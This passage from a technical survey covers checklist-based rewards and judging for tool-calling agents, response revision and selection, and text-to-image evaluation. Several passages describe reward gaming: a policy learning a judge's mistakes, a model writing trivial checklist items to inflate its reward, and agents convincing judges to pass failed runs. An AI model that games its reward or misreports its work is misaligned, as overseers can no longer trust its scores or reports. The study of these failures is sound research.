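Averaging can't be the full explanation, though, because it also shrinks the signal. Satisfying one more item changes the average by 0.05, which is less than the typical error, but changes that item's own verdict by 1. Passing rewards back may do more harm. In the van example, the useless repeated calculation at step 3 would share the credit for D2 and D3. The policy could also learn a judge's consistent mistakes faster when the reward is tied to the exact step that caused them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GRPO's normalization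 amplifies the noise too, but they replace the standard deviation in the denominator with 1, which removes the usual cause. They report only reward curves for the three versions, so the effect on benchmark scores is unknown.

Later results also suggest that the design of fine-grained rewards matters more than their number. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on airline customer service. The model passed 58% of test tasks before training, 68% after training with a reward only for the outcome, and 54% after training with additional rewards for each turn. The turn rewards had gone to simple lookups, which were equally common in successful and failed runs. After the researchers set each reward according to how well the action predicted success, the model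 reached 69.5%. They attribute about 70% of the original gap to a lower learning rate, so the comparison is weak evidence against rewards per turn. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) also traces collapses in this kind of training to how credit is assigned to individual steps.

A compromise is to score the whole run once and then divide the result among the steps. In *DRACO* (2026), Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues have the judge name the steps responsible for each verdict. If a run has the advantage $A$, each token in step $j$ receives

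$$a_j = A \cdot \frac{N\,w_j}{n_j \sum_k w_k}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of tokens in the step and $N$ the number in all steps. For a run that did better than its group, $w_j$ is the share of passed items among those that cite the step. For a worse run, it is the share of failed ones. With an advantage of 1 and two equally long steps whose items passed at rates of 100% and 50%, the steps receive 1.33 and 0.67. The average stays at 1, and no step in a good run receives a negative advantage.

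Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on AppWorld, a set of nine simulated apps with automatic tests of whether a task succeeded. They compared one fixed checklist for all tasks with checklists written for each task from the instruction and the agent's own attempts.

| Training reward | Standard tasks | Harder tasks | Harder tasks solved in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 69.4% | 49.7% | 31.7% |
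| Automatic tests | 80.0% | 59.9% | 40.4% |
| Fixed list, whole run | 81.1% | 60.5% | 45.6% |
| Fixed list, divided by step | 81.9% | 59.4% | 41.9% |
| Task-specific list, whole run | 82.1% | 59.3% | 42.5% |
| Task-specific list, divided by step | 85.3% | 61.5% | 43.9% |

Dividing the credit helped most when the list was specific to the task, presumably because a general item rarely applies to a particular step. But on the harder tasks, the fixed list without step credit was almost as good, and more consistent over repeated attempts. Gandhi and colleagues didn't measure how much results vary between training runs, so small differences may be due to chance. Their main judge, GPT-5.4, is far stronger than CM2's, which has only 3 billion active parameters. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that finer rewards might work with less noise.

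Other methods keep CM2's rule of rewarding only new progress. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains research agents and credits a web page only for evidence the agent didn't already have for a checklist item. Adding this credit to the reward for the final report raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on four benchmarks from 58.2 to 61.7. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward for every useful action with a bonus for conditions met for the first time. Removing the bonus lowered performance more than removing the reward for useful actions, but using the bonus alone lowered success on household tasks from 92.0% to 88.3%.

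### What CM2 gained over imitation

CM2 starts from an 8-billion-parameter base model. The researchers finetuned it on 8,000 conversations, then trained two versions of the finetuned model on a second set of similar size. One version learned to imitate the recorded conversations, and the other learned from the checklists. The table also includes the 30-billion-parameter model that served as the judge and an existing 8-billion-parameter reasoning model.

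| Model | τ²-Bench | BFCL-V4, multi-turn | BFCL-V4, web search | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First finetuning | 18.6 | 19.4 | 14.0 | 56.2 |
| Further finetuning | 18.4 | 26.8 | 13.5 | 55.3 |
| CM2 | 26.8 | 36.5 | 27.5 | 68.2 |
| Judge model | 32.0 | 34.3 | 20.5 | 65.2 |
| 8B reasoning model | 32.0 | 37.0 | 15.0 | 65.5 |

The paper summarizes these gains as 8 points on τ²-Bench (customer service), 10 on BFCL-V4 (tool calls), and 12 on ToolSandbox (conversations with tools that keep track of changes). The 10 points are the gain over the further finetuning on the multi-turn part of BFCL-V4. The gain over the first finetuning on that part is 17 points.

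CM2 also beat its own judge on three of the four measures, so the policy didn't simply copy the judge's ability. It scored below the judge on τ²-Bench, probably because training allowed 10,000 tokens and 30 turns, while the benchmark can require more than 30,000 tokens and 200 turns. A second experiment used 5,000 conversations resembling the benchmark and started from the reasoning model. CM2 raised its score from 32.0 to 41.4, while imitation reached only 32.8. The score on telecom tasks, which the new data didn't cover, rose from 22.4 to 37.0.

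These are large gains, but imitation is the only other training method in the comparison. Reinforcement learning with a single verdict on each conversation might have produced some of the same improvement, since it also lets the agent practise on its own attempts. The training took 680 hours on 64 processors, so writing the checklists added very little to the total cost.

### What recordings and simulated tools leave out

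CM2 trains an agent on more than 5,000 tools, none of which runs during training. If the agent makes exactly the recorded call, it receives the recorded result. Otherwise, a language model invents a plausible result based on examples in the conversation. These results may be inconsistent, so a booking that the agent has cancelled might reappear in a later search. The benchmarks do run their tools, and the agent's results on them show that much of what it learned carries over. However, they don't cover slow services, changing interfaces or the consequences of a wrong payment.

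An invented result can also make a checklist wrong. Suppose the agent enters a longer loan term than the recorded assistant did, and the simulated tool returns a payment of $480. The agent should now write the caption, but D3 still forbids this. GPT-5's instructions allow different routes to the same result, but here the result has changed.

Recordings also provide little information about how to recover from errors. The labelling prompt tells GPT-5 to assume that tool calls contain no errors and to leave failed attempts out of the checklist. Because the user messages are fixed, the agent also never practises with a user who answers the clarifying questions it asks.

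In an outside test, Zhou and colleagues found a related weakness. They retrained CM2 on a smaller scale, apparently with half the conversations and groups of 16 attempts instead of 48. It scored 61.2 on ToolSandbox, compared with 68.2 in the original paper. On When2Call, which tests whether a model should answer, call a tool, ask for information or decline, it reached 43.8% accuracy, with a 75% rate of unsupported tool calls. CM2 did help, since the first finetuning alone reached only 19.2% accuracy. But its training data leaves out simple conversations, and its labelling prompt forbids limits on the number of tool calls, so training does little to discourage unnecessary calls.

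Zhou and colleagues labelled the correct kind of action at up to two important turns per conversation and added a reward for choosing it. Accuracy rose to 62.3%, and unsupported calls fell to 50%. With the labels but without a term that compares the model's confidence in correct and incorrect actions, accuracy was 31.4%, below CM2's.

A list drawn from a successful conversation is also unlikely to mention harmful actions that the recorded assistant never took. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), which also trains agents with simulated tools, gives each task a set of forbidden behaviours, such as rebooting a system, and sets the whole reward to zero if the agent does any of them. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) fixes the list before any run and requires every item to quote the task. The list therefore can't favour the route one agent took, but it may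 miss needs that become visible only during the task.

A judge also has to distinguish what an agent did from what it says it did. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that a judge can pass a failed run because the agent describes it convincingly. To prevent one version of this error, CM2's judge has a rule not to count tool calls that appear only in the agent's reasoning.

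## Checklists for revising and choosing responses

Checklists can also improve responses without training when they are used to revise a response or choose among several. The model can instead write a checklist first and use it to plan its answer.

Revision takes five steps:

1. A language model writes a checklist for the instruction.
2. The model writes a response, and a judge grades it on every item.
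3. If the response satisfies every item, the system returns it.
4. Otherwise, the model receives the instruction, its response and the failed items, and writes a new version.
5. The judge grades the new version, and the cycle repeats until every item passes or the system reaches a set number of rounds.

Selection is simpler:

1. A language model writes a checklist for the instruction.
2. The model writes $N$ responses.
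3. The judge grades each response on the same checklist.
4. The system returns the response with the highest score.

In the Paris example, Response A has three bullet points about the city but contains the forbidden word "travel". With revision, the model would be told that it had failed that item and could change "travel by metro" to "take the metro". With selection, the system can only choose from responses the model has already written. Suppose there are four candidates, and the checklist items have weights of 100 for the bullet count, 100 for the subject and 50 for the forbidden word.

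| Candidate | What is wrong | Pass rate | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Contains "travel" | 2/3 | 0.8 |
| B | Has four bullet points and contains "travel" | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| C | Has a bullet point about Versailles | 2/3 | 0.6 |
| D | Has four bullet points | 2/3 | 0.6 |

Three candidates have the same pass rate. A scores highest once the weights are applied, but it still fails a condition, so the best plan is to choose A and then revise it.

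Ties are common because a list of three items allows only four pass rates. When Liu and Wang graded pairs of responses from several benchmarks, 41% to 42% of the pairs tied on hard rules. The judge's quality scores, which break such ties, favoured the better response 58% to 59% of the time, slightly better than chance. In revision, a tie between the old and new versions is a reason to keep the old one, because rewriting may have damaged something the list doesn't cover.

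### Finding a fault and fixing it

To revise a response well, a model has to identify what is wrong and correct it. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) tests these abilities on 1,000 difficult problems in 11 fields, including questions from the California bar exam and essay questions from South Korean universities. Each problem has a checklist, with 9.9 items on average. Language models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, and the researchers then corrected them. Experts with doctorates considered 96.1% of 854 sampled items appropriate.

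Each model wrote a first response and could revise it up to four times, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. In one setting, the model received no guidance and decided when to stop. In another, it saw the whole checklist but not which items it had failed. In a third, it received feedback on the failed items. The table shows strict success for the first response and the last revision in each setting. Lee and colleagues showed the whole checklist to only two models.

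| Model | First response | No guidance | Checklist shown | Failed items named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | – | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | – | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | – | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | – | 30.1% |

Revision without guidance barely improved responses. Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro which checklist items it had failed added 63 points to the unguided result, and showing it only the checklist produced 70% of that gain. The difficulty was therefore mainly in identifying what a good answer needed, and less in checking the answer against known criteria. Llama-3.1-70B's gain divides in about the same way. Llama-3.1-8B also had trouble making the corrections, since 70% of its responses were still incomplete after four rounds of precise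 feedback.

The guided scores probably overstate how well models can fix mistakes. A checklist item written from the reference answer to a math problem may contain the solution, and a model that copies it has not corrected its reasoning. The same judge and checklist also produce both the feedback and the final grade, so the grade doesn't show whether the response improved in other ways. When Lee and colleagues gave feedback on only half of the checklist items, models fixed the problems it covered but still struggled with the rest. These models are all older than Gemini 4 and GPT-6, which may revise better without help.

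### When revision makes a response worse

A revision can also undo something that was right. On its second unguided revision, DeepSeek-R1 failed 43% of the items it had previously satisfied. Its strict success rate hardly changed, so most of these new failures were probably in responses that already failed at least one other item.

In Self-TICK, a method from Cook and colleagues, a model writes a checklist and revises a response using the items that the response failed. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reprints their results for a single round, along with those for Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes its own response without a checklist.

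| Tasks | Command-R+: first response | Self-Refine | Self-TICK | GPT-4o: first response | Self-Refine | Self-TICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32.0 | 23.7 | 35.8 | 55.4 | 47.1 | 56.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.6 | 60.5 | 75.8 | 73.3 | 62.8 | 76.2 |
| Data analysis | 25.9 | 5.3 | 29.8 | 52.4 | 27.2 | 52.5 |
| Reasoning | 29.2 | 30.0 | 37.0 | 53.3 | 52.7 | 53.3 |

Much of the checklist's value here comes from preventing revisions that make responses worse. Self-Refine cut GPT-4o's data analysis score almost in half, while Self-TICK left it unchanged. Self-TICK's largest gain for either model was Command-R+'s 7.8 points on reasoning, although *Beyond Output Critique* describes its gains on reasoning-related tasks as modest.

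In an earlier study, *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM*, Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) show how much the results depend on the judge. They split an instruction into separate constraints, had a "critic" model check the response against each one, and revised the response if it violated any. They tested this with Mistral 7B, now a very old model, for up to ten rounds. The test sets were IFEval and RealInstruct, which has 302 requests from real users with an average of 3.5 constraints each. The table shows strict success.

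| Source of the constraints | Critic | RealInstruct | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | – | 76.8% | 60.1% |
| Mistral | Mistral | 75.2% | 60.1% |
| Mistral | Fine-tuned Mistral | 80.5% | 60.8% |
| Human-checked | Mistral | 78.5% | 62.3% |
| Human-checked | Fine-tuned Mistral | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| Human-checked | The benchmark's own grader | 93.7% | 80.4% |

Mistral could not improve its responses when it wrote the checklist and graded the responses itself. Fine-tuning the critic on GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts and using a better checklist both helped, but an ideal critic produced the largest gain. The last row is an upper limit because the same grader supplied the feedback and the final score. All the revision results are slightly overstated, since each comes from the number of rounds that scored best.

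A simple calculation shows why a mediocre critic can do harm. Let $g$ be the share of first responses that are already complete. For an incomplete response, the critic notices a failure with probability $d$, and revision then completes the response with probability $c$. For a complete response, the critic raises a false alarm with probability $f$, and the needless revision breaks something with probability $h$. One round changes strict success by

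$$(1-g)\,d\,c - g\,f\,h$$

Suppose $d$ and $c$ are both 0.5, $f$ is 0.2 and $h$ is 0.3. If 77% of first responses are complete, revision raises strict success by 1.1 points. If 95% are complete, revision with the same critic lowers it by 4.5 points. A stronger model therefore needs a more careful critic, because more of its first responses are already complete and revision can make them worse.

Meeting more conditions can also make a response worse in other respects. Ferraz and colleagues had a separate judge compare the overall quality of the first and final versions whenever DeCRIM revised a response. With the fine-tuned critic and Mistral's own list, the judge preferred the final version in 37.1% of cases on RealInstruct and the first in 22.0%. On IFEval, whose artificial conditions are harder to meet, it preferred the final version in 17.1% and the first in 29.5%. Even with the ideal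 critic, which raised strict success on IFEval by 20 points, the judge preferred the first version more often (30.6% against 20.4%).

### Choosing among several responses

Selecting among responses can't make a good one worse, but a poor judge may not choose it. Liu and Wang tested their checklist writer and judge, both 4-billion-parameter models, on 16 responses per instruction from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used IFEval and MulDimIF, two benchmarks with conditions that code can check.

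| How the response is chosen | IFEval | MulDimIF |
|---|---|---|
| A single response, with no selection | 75.3 | 49.2 |
| Strongest competing reward model | 81.4 | 55.2 |
| Liu and Wang's checklists and judge | 85.1 | 60.3 |
| The benchmark's own checks | 89.9 | 69.5 |

Checklist selection achieved 67% of the possible gain on IFEval and 55% on MulDimIF, while the strongest competing method achieved 41% and 30%. It did better with four candidates than any competing method did with 16.

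These results don't show how much of the advantage comes from the checklist. Liu and Wang's judge can run code, which helps a lot on both benchmarks. In one of their examples, a response about choosing a college had to contain the letter "p" at least 15 times. Their model and Rubric-ARM wrote nearly the same rule for this. In all six runs, Liu and Wang's judge counted the letters with a program and chose the response with 16. Rubric-ARM's judge only read the text and chose the response with 13 every time.

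All the competing models in Liu and Wang's paper also write out reasoning or criteria before they judge, so the comparison doesn't include ordinary reward models that output only a score. Jian and colleagues' earlier test included them, and the model that wrote criteria was usually better at choosing from eight responses.

The advantage is smaller on questions that depend on knowledge. *C2* (2026) compares a reward model that uses written criteria with one that only reasons, both built on Qwen3-8B. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the model with criteria chose a correct answer from 16 responses 47.5% of the time, and the model without them did so 44.4% of the time, a difference of about six questions.

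Ferraz and colleagues compared revision with repeated sampling, a kind of selection in which the system generated new responses until the critic accepted one or the system reached its limit. With human-checked constraints and Mistral as the critic, revision reached 78.5% on RealInstruct and repeated sampling reached 76.5%. With the ideal critic, revision was slightly ahead on RealInstruct (93.7% to 92.8%) and slightly behind on IFEval (80.4% to 81.7%). Even a weak critic's feedback may point the model towards a real problem, and repeated sampling doesn't use that feedback. But this test stopped at the first acceptable response and never ranked the candidates by score, so it probably understates how well selection works with a weak judge.

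### What the judging costs

The number of judge calls depends on the number of responses and whether the judge grades the items together or separately. The approximate numbers of calls for $N$ responses and $K$ items are as follows, including one call to write the checklist where there is one.

| Method | Calls | With 16 responses and 5 items |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing responses in pairs | $N-1$ | 15 |
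| One overall score per response | $N$ | 16 |
| Whole checklist in one call per response | $N+1$ | 17 |
| One call per checklist item | $NK+1$ | 81 |
| One round of revision, one call per item | $2K+1$ | 11 |

The count for pairwise comparison comes from a procedure in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) that compares the best response so far with each new one. The count in the last row covers only two responses and includes grading before and after the revision. DeCRIM revised only about a quarter of its responses, so the average count for revision can be lower still. But rounds of revision must run one after another, whereas a system can generate and grade 16 candidates at the same time.

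Calls also vary in length. The median judging example in Liu and Wang's training data has about 3,100 tokens, so judging 16 responses at that length would take around 50,000 tokens. An ordinary reward model uses far less compute because it writes no explanation.

Grading all the items in one call saves money but can reduce accuracy. In Ferraz and colleagues' tests, GPT-4-Turbo identified failed constraints with an F1 score of 48.5 out of 100 when it graded all the constraints together, which cost $4.10. Grading them separately raised the score to 54.8 and cost $6.50, and adding written reasoning to the separate calls raised it to 65.5 and cost $8.30. But *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which judges that considered a detailed list as a whole did better on tasks where completeness mattered. Separate items can make it harder to notice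 what is missing from the response.

One compromise is to use less computation on each candidate and more on the chosen response. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a judge reads the whole checklist and gives each candidate one score from 0 to 100. A second judge then grades only the chosen response item by item, although the paper uses this step to evaluate the selection method.

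Skipping checklist items reduces grading only modestly. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical model to pick the most informative items. On average, it could leave out 19.6% of the items before the correlation with full grading fell below 0.95, compared with 9.0% with random selection. This test concerned training rewards, and choosing a single best response may be more sensitive to a missing item.

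### Writing the checklist before the answer

The third use needs no judge when the model answers. *Think-with-Rubrics* trains a model to write a checklist and then a response in the same output, so that the response can follow the list. Qwen3-8B-Base first imitated 5,000 examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash and then learned by reinforcement on 27,000 instructions that came with reference checklists. The reward is

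$$R = 0.3\,S(y, r^*) + 0.5\,S(y, \hat r) + 0.2\,F(\hat r)$$

where $y$ is the response, $r^*$ the reference checklist and $\hat r$ the model's own. $S$ is the weighted share of items that the response satisfies, with explicit requirements counting twice as much as general principles. $F$ rewards output in the correct format with a suitable number of items. For a list of $n$ items,

$$F = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|n - 10|}{5}\right)$$

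The table compares this with a baseline that also reasons before answering but writes no checklist and trains only on the reference lists. The IFEval and IFBench scores are strict success rates.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | InFoBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning, reference lists | 59.7 | 22.1 | 80.2 | 54.0 |
| Own list first, imitation only | 61.0 | 19.1 | 79.6 | 53.2 |
| Own list first, rewarded on reference lists | 64.9 | 23.1 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
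| Own list first, rewarded on own lists | 64.7 | 25.9 | 81.0 | 57.2 |
| Own list first, rewarded on both | 65.6 | 24.8 | 83.2 | 57.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from having the model write a checklist first. With rewards from the reference checklists alone, this step raised the average by 2.8 points, and also rewarding the model for satisfying its own checklist added another 1.1 points. The model's checklists are shorter than free reasoning, at 231 tokens compared with 401. On EvalAgent, a set of open-ended tasks with expert criteria, the share of criteria met rose from 40.0% to 50.1%.

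The model could write items it can easily satisfy, which $F$ is meant to prevent. Without $F$'s rule on the number of items, the lists for EvalAgent shrank from 8.3 items to 4.5 and the score fell to 45.6%. For one task about describing an artwork, the list had two broad items instead of 13.

However, the rule counts items without testing whether they are useful. Suppose a response satisfies 80% of the reference list. If the model writes ten demanding items and the response satisfies 80% of them, the reward is 0.84. If the model writes ten trivial items and the response satisfies them all, the reward is 0.94. The rule can also penalize a good list. The correct checklist for the Paris instruction has three items, but $F$ is 0 for any list with five or fewer, so the model can raise its reward by adding unnecessary items.

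The results for the model trained only on its own lists suggest that such a drift may occur. Its responses satisfied 69.0% of its own criteria on IFEval, up from 58.9% before reinforcement learning, but this could mean better responses, easier criteria or both. Another model that used these lists to judge responses on RewardBench 2 was 68.1% accurate, compared with 71.7% using lists from before reinforcement learning and 74.6% using lists from the model trained on the reference lists. *Think-with-Rubrics* attributes the decline to the lists becoming cues for the model's own writing instead of general criteria for evaluation. That is plausible, since the model's own responses improved, but it also means that the model's score on its own checklist is poor evidence of a good response.

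## Yes/no questions for checking images against their prompts

A prompt for a text-to-image model also contains separate requirements. "A red cube on a blue table" calls for a cube, a table, a colour for each, and the cube to be on the table. Before InFoBench appeared, researchers were already checking images with yes/no questions because the usual automatic measure gave only one number for the whole prompt.

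### What a similarity score misses

That measure is CLIPScore. It relies on CLIP, a pair of neural networks that turn a text and an image into two lists of numbers, called embeddings. If $u$ is the embedding of the prompt and $v$ that of the image, the score depends on the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A single embedding of the whole prompt tends to lose information about how the parts fit together. If the prompt asks for a red cube on a blue table, a picture of a blue cube on a red table may score almost as well as a correct one, because it contains the same objects and colours. *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) notes that CLIP is also bad at counting objects. According to *T2I-FineEval* (Hosseini, Izadi and colleagues, 2025), CLIPScore doesn't reveal when a model gives an attribute to the wrong object or gets a spatial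 relation wrong.

The score is also hard to interpret. Cho, Hu and colleagues point out in *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (2023) that a CLIPScore of 0.3 is rather low for a realistic image but high for pixel art. Even if the scale were consistent, a developer couldn't tell from a low score whether the colour, the number of objects or the position was wrong.

### TIFA: questions with known answers

TIFA replaces the similarity score with a short test about the image:

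1. GPT-3 lists the elements of the prompt and assigns each to one of 12 categories, such as colour, counting or spatial relation.
2. It writes two questions about each element. For "three" in "a photo of three dogs", one question is "Are there three dogs?" and the other is "How many dogs are there?", with the options 1 to 4.
3. A second language model answers the questions from the text of the prompt. TIFA discards any question on which the two models disagree.
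4. A visual question-answering model, which acts as the judge, answers the remaining questions from the image.

For a prompt $T$, an image $I$ and $N$ questions, the score is

$$\text{faithfulness}(T, I) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[A_i^{\text{judge}} = A_i\big]$$

where $A_i$ is the known answer to question $i$ and $A_i^{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's answer. This is the pass rate of a checklist, except that the right answer may be "3" or "red" instead of "yes". The score for an image model is the average over all prompts, so each prompt counts equally, whereas InFoBench's DRFR gives longer lists more weight.

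To test the measure, Hu and colleagues had people rate 800 images from five models on a scale from 1 to 5. TIFA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with these ratings, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore and 0.34 for the best method that first turned the image into a caption. With the weakest of five judges, TIFA's correlation fell to 0.49, which was still well above the alternatives.

The test somewhat favoured TIFA because annotators were told to base their ratings on how many elements of the prompt were missing or wrong, which is close to what TIFA counts. The ratings show that TIFA measures faithfulness to the prompt, but people might still prefer an image with a lower score.

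### Questions about objects that aren't there

If an object was missing, the annotators also had to count its colour, its position and everything else about it as missing. TIFA's formula has no such rule. TIFA asks the judge every question regardless of the earlier answers, and judges often answer questions about absent objects as if the objects were there. Cho and colleagues give the example of a judge that finds no motorcycle in an image but then answers that the motorcycle is blue.

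Their method, Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), is named after the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose work on meaning inspired how it splits a sentence into simple propositions. A language model first lists the propositions in the prompt, such as "there is a cube" and "the cube is red". It then turns each one into a yes/no question, and finally records which questions make sense only if the answer to another is "yes". For example, the question about the cube's colour is a "child" of the question about whether the cube exists.

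Suppose an image model is given the prompt "a red cube on a blue table" and produces an image of a red ball on a blue table. The answers in the third column are invented, but they contain the kind of mistake that Cho and colleagues describe.

| Question | Depends on | Every question asked | Failed parent fails its children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a cube? | – | no | no |
| 2. Is there a table? | – | yes | yes |
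| 3. Is the cube red? | 1 | yes | no |
| 4. Is the table blue? | 2 | yes | yes |
| 5. Is the cube on the table? | 1 and 2 | yes | no |
| Share of "yes" answers | | 4/5 | 2/5 |

Without the rule, the picture of the ball scores 80%, and so would a picture of a red cube on a brown table, although the cube picture is closer to the prompt. With the rule, the ball picture scores 40% and the cube picture still scores 80%.

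Cho and colleagues describe the children of a failed question as "skipped". If that also means leaving them out of the total, the ball scores 2/3. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) and their later work, Ban, Xie and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by counting every such child as a "no".

The rule gives more weight to questions that others depend on. One prompt in that later work calls for a colouring-book page with a mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys, and has 16 questions. Seven of them depend on the question of whether there is a mandala, so an image without one fails all eight and loses half the points. This is usually reasonable, and TOWER's tree similarly gives basic questions about a text more weight than questions about details.

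But a mistaken "no" also does more harm, as with CM2's prerequisites for agents. Ban and colleagues give an example in which Gemini 3 Flash judged an image of the god Vishnu under a sacred tree. It accepted the tree, its green leaves and the sunlight filtering through it when it received the questions one at a time. When it received them all together, it rejected the tree, and the rule then cancelled the leaves and the sunlight as well.

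Scores from DSG's questions correlated better with human ratings than scores from TIFA's for two of the three judges that Cho and colleagues tried. The correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.57 with PaLI and from 0.35 to 0.46 with mPLUG, but fell from 0.46 to 0.44 with Instruct-BLIP. The ordering of DSG's questions can't account for all of the improvement, because the questions themselves were also better written. Experts found that 96.5% of them covered a single fact, compared with 78.5% of TIFA's, and that far fewer were duplicates.

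The 0.35 is also a reason for caution when comparing such correlations across papers. Hu and colleagues had reported 0.60 for TIFA's questions with the same judge, 160 prompts and five image models. The two groups may have used different human ratings or different images, but whatever the reason, the difference between their results is larger than DSG's improvement.

### Wrong questions and wrong answers

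Both the language model that writes the questions and the judge that answers them make mistakes. Mistakes in the questions seem to be less common for simple prompts. People reviewed 1,000 of TIFA's filtered questions and found only seven unreasonable ones. For 30 prompts, DSG's questions covered every proposition that experts had listed, and 92% of the questions matched one of those propositions.

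Some of the remaining questions can't be answered by looking at the image. For example, a prompt about giraffes in "their enclosure" led to a question about whether the enclosure belongs to the giraffes. Prompts from real users cause more trouble because they often contain phrases such as "highly detailed", "elegant" or "8k". A language model can easily turn these phrases into questions, but even people disagree on the answers.

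In 2023, the judge's answers were the larger problem. The next table shows how often PaLI, the best judge in Cho and colleagues' test, matched human answers.

| Subject of the question | Answers matching people |
|---|---|
| Colour | 83.6% |
| Whole objects | 82.6% |
| Spatial relations | 78.3% |
| Counts | 67.4% |
| Style | 21.1% |
| Written text in the image | 13.7% |

A score of 13.7% is far below what random guessing would get on yes/no questions. It was this low because PaLI almost always answered "yes" if the image contained any text, while the image models of the time rarely spelled the text correctly. People also read the questions more strictly than PaLI did. If a sign was supposed to say "no dogs", they expected it to contain only those words.

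These mistakes made images look better than they were. PaLI gave three image models scores between 80% and 84%, while people answering the same questions gave them between 59% and 66%. Both put the models in the same order, so PaLI was accurate enough to rank these models, but not to tell a developer whether a particular sign was spelled correctly.

Judges have improved since then. For *Arena-T2I Hard*, a person answered 1,810 questions about 100 images, and Gemini 3 Flash matched 93.0% of the answers. Qwen3.5-27B, which is easier to run during training, matched 91.9%. About 70% of the person's answers were "yes", so a judge that always answered "yes" would match about 70%.

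A third judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, was only about five points less accurate, but its errors would be much more harmful in training. It recognized 99% of the requirements that images met but rejected only 49% of those they failed, so it would give an image model credit for about half of its failures.

### A harder benchmark for current models

Image models have improved too, and the older question-based benchmarks no longer separate the best ones. Ban and colleagues tested 11 leading systems on DSG's prompts, and all scored between 0.84 and 0.95. In June 2026, they published Arena-T2I Hard, a set of 310 much longer prompts from users of Arena, a site where people compare images from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The average prompt has about 430 words and comes with 31 questions written by Gemini 3 Pro.

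The table shows six of the 11 systems. The scores are the average share of "yes" answers, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge.

| Image model | Arena-T2I Hard | DSG prompts | Rank on Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.855 | 0.946 | 3 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 0.934 | 8 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.796 | 0.942 | 4 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 0.914 | 29 |
| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | 0.609 | 0.837 | 15 |
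| Ideogram 3 | 0.523 | 0.855 | 42 |

Even the best system missed about four or five requirements per prompt. One portrait prompt described a woman with two pupils in each eye, a lip ring, a tattoo with specified wording and dozens of other details, and Gemini 3 Pro Image failed about 17 of its 74 questions. The comparison leaves out newer models such as Nano Banana 2, so the best current score may be higher.

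Users' votes are a poor guide to how closely a model follows a long prompt. Recraft V4 ranks 29th on Arena but came fourth on the benchmark, while Hunyuan Image 3.0 ranks 15th and came tenth. Part of this difference may arise because most Arena prompts are much shorter than the benchmark's. Voters may also be choosing the more attractive image and overlooking a missing detail.

One Google model wrote the questions, another judged the images, and a third ranked first. To test whether the question writer affected the ranking, Ban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write a second set and kept the same judge. Every system's score fell by between 0.05 and 0.09, but none moved by more than one place. With the new questions, Grok Imagine took first place by 0.001, so the top two are best regarded as tied. The two sets agreed less well on single prompts, with an average correlation of 0.67 between the systems'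 scores. The ranking depends on averaging over many prompts, and the score for one image depends a good deal on which model wrote the questions.

### The share of "yes" answers as a training reward

The same questions can supply a reward for training an image model. Ban and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write 182,230 questions for 10,000 prompts from Arena, with an average of 18.2 questions per prompt and a maximum of 70.

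*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same number of questions. The judge first answers the questions that don't depend on any others, then moves level by level through the rest. If a question depends on one that failed, it counts as "no" without being sent to the judge. The image's reward is the share of "yes" answers, so an image can earn partial credit.

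This reward teaches a model to follow prompts but does little to improve how images look. In the June paper, training FLUX.1-dev on the questions alone improved its share of "yes" answers by 6.8% but lowered its score on PickScore by 2.5%. PickScore is a reward model trained on people's choices between images, and it mostly measures attractiveness. Training on PickScore alone lowered the share of "yes" answers by 1.1%. Training another image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with HPSv3, a stronger preference model, lowered the share by about 14%.

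The obvious remedy is to add the two rewards together. But if preference scores vary by 1 point among the images for a prompt and the shares of "yes" answers by 0.05, the sum will depend almost entirely on the preferences. Ban and colleagues therefore put each reward on the same scale before adding them. For image $i$ in a group of images made from the same prompt, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{p_i - \operatorname{mean}(p)}{\operatorname{std}(p)} + \frac{f_i - \operatorname{mean}(f)}{\operatorname{std}(f)}$$

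where $p_i$ is the preference score and $f_i$ the share of "yes" answers. This is GRPO's formula applied to each reward separately.

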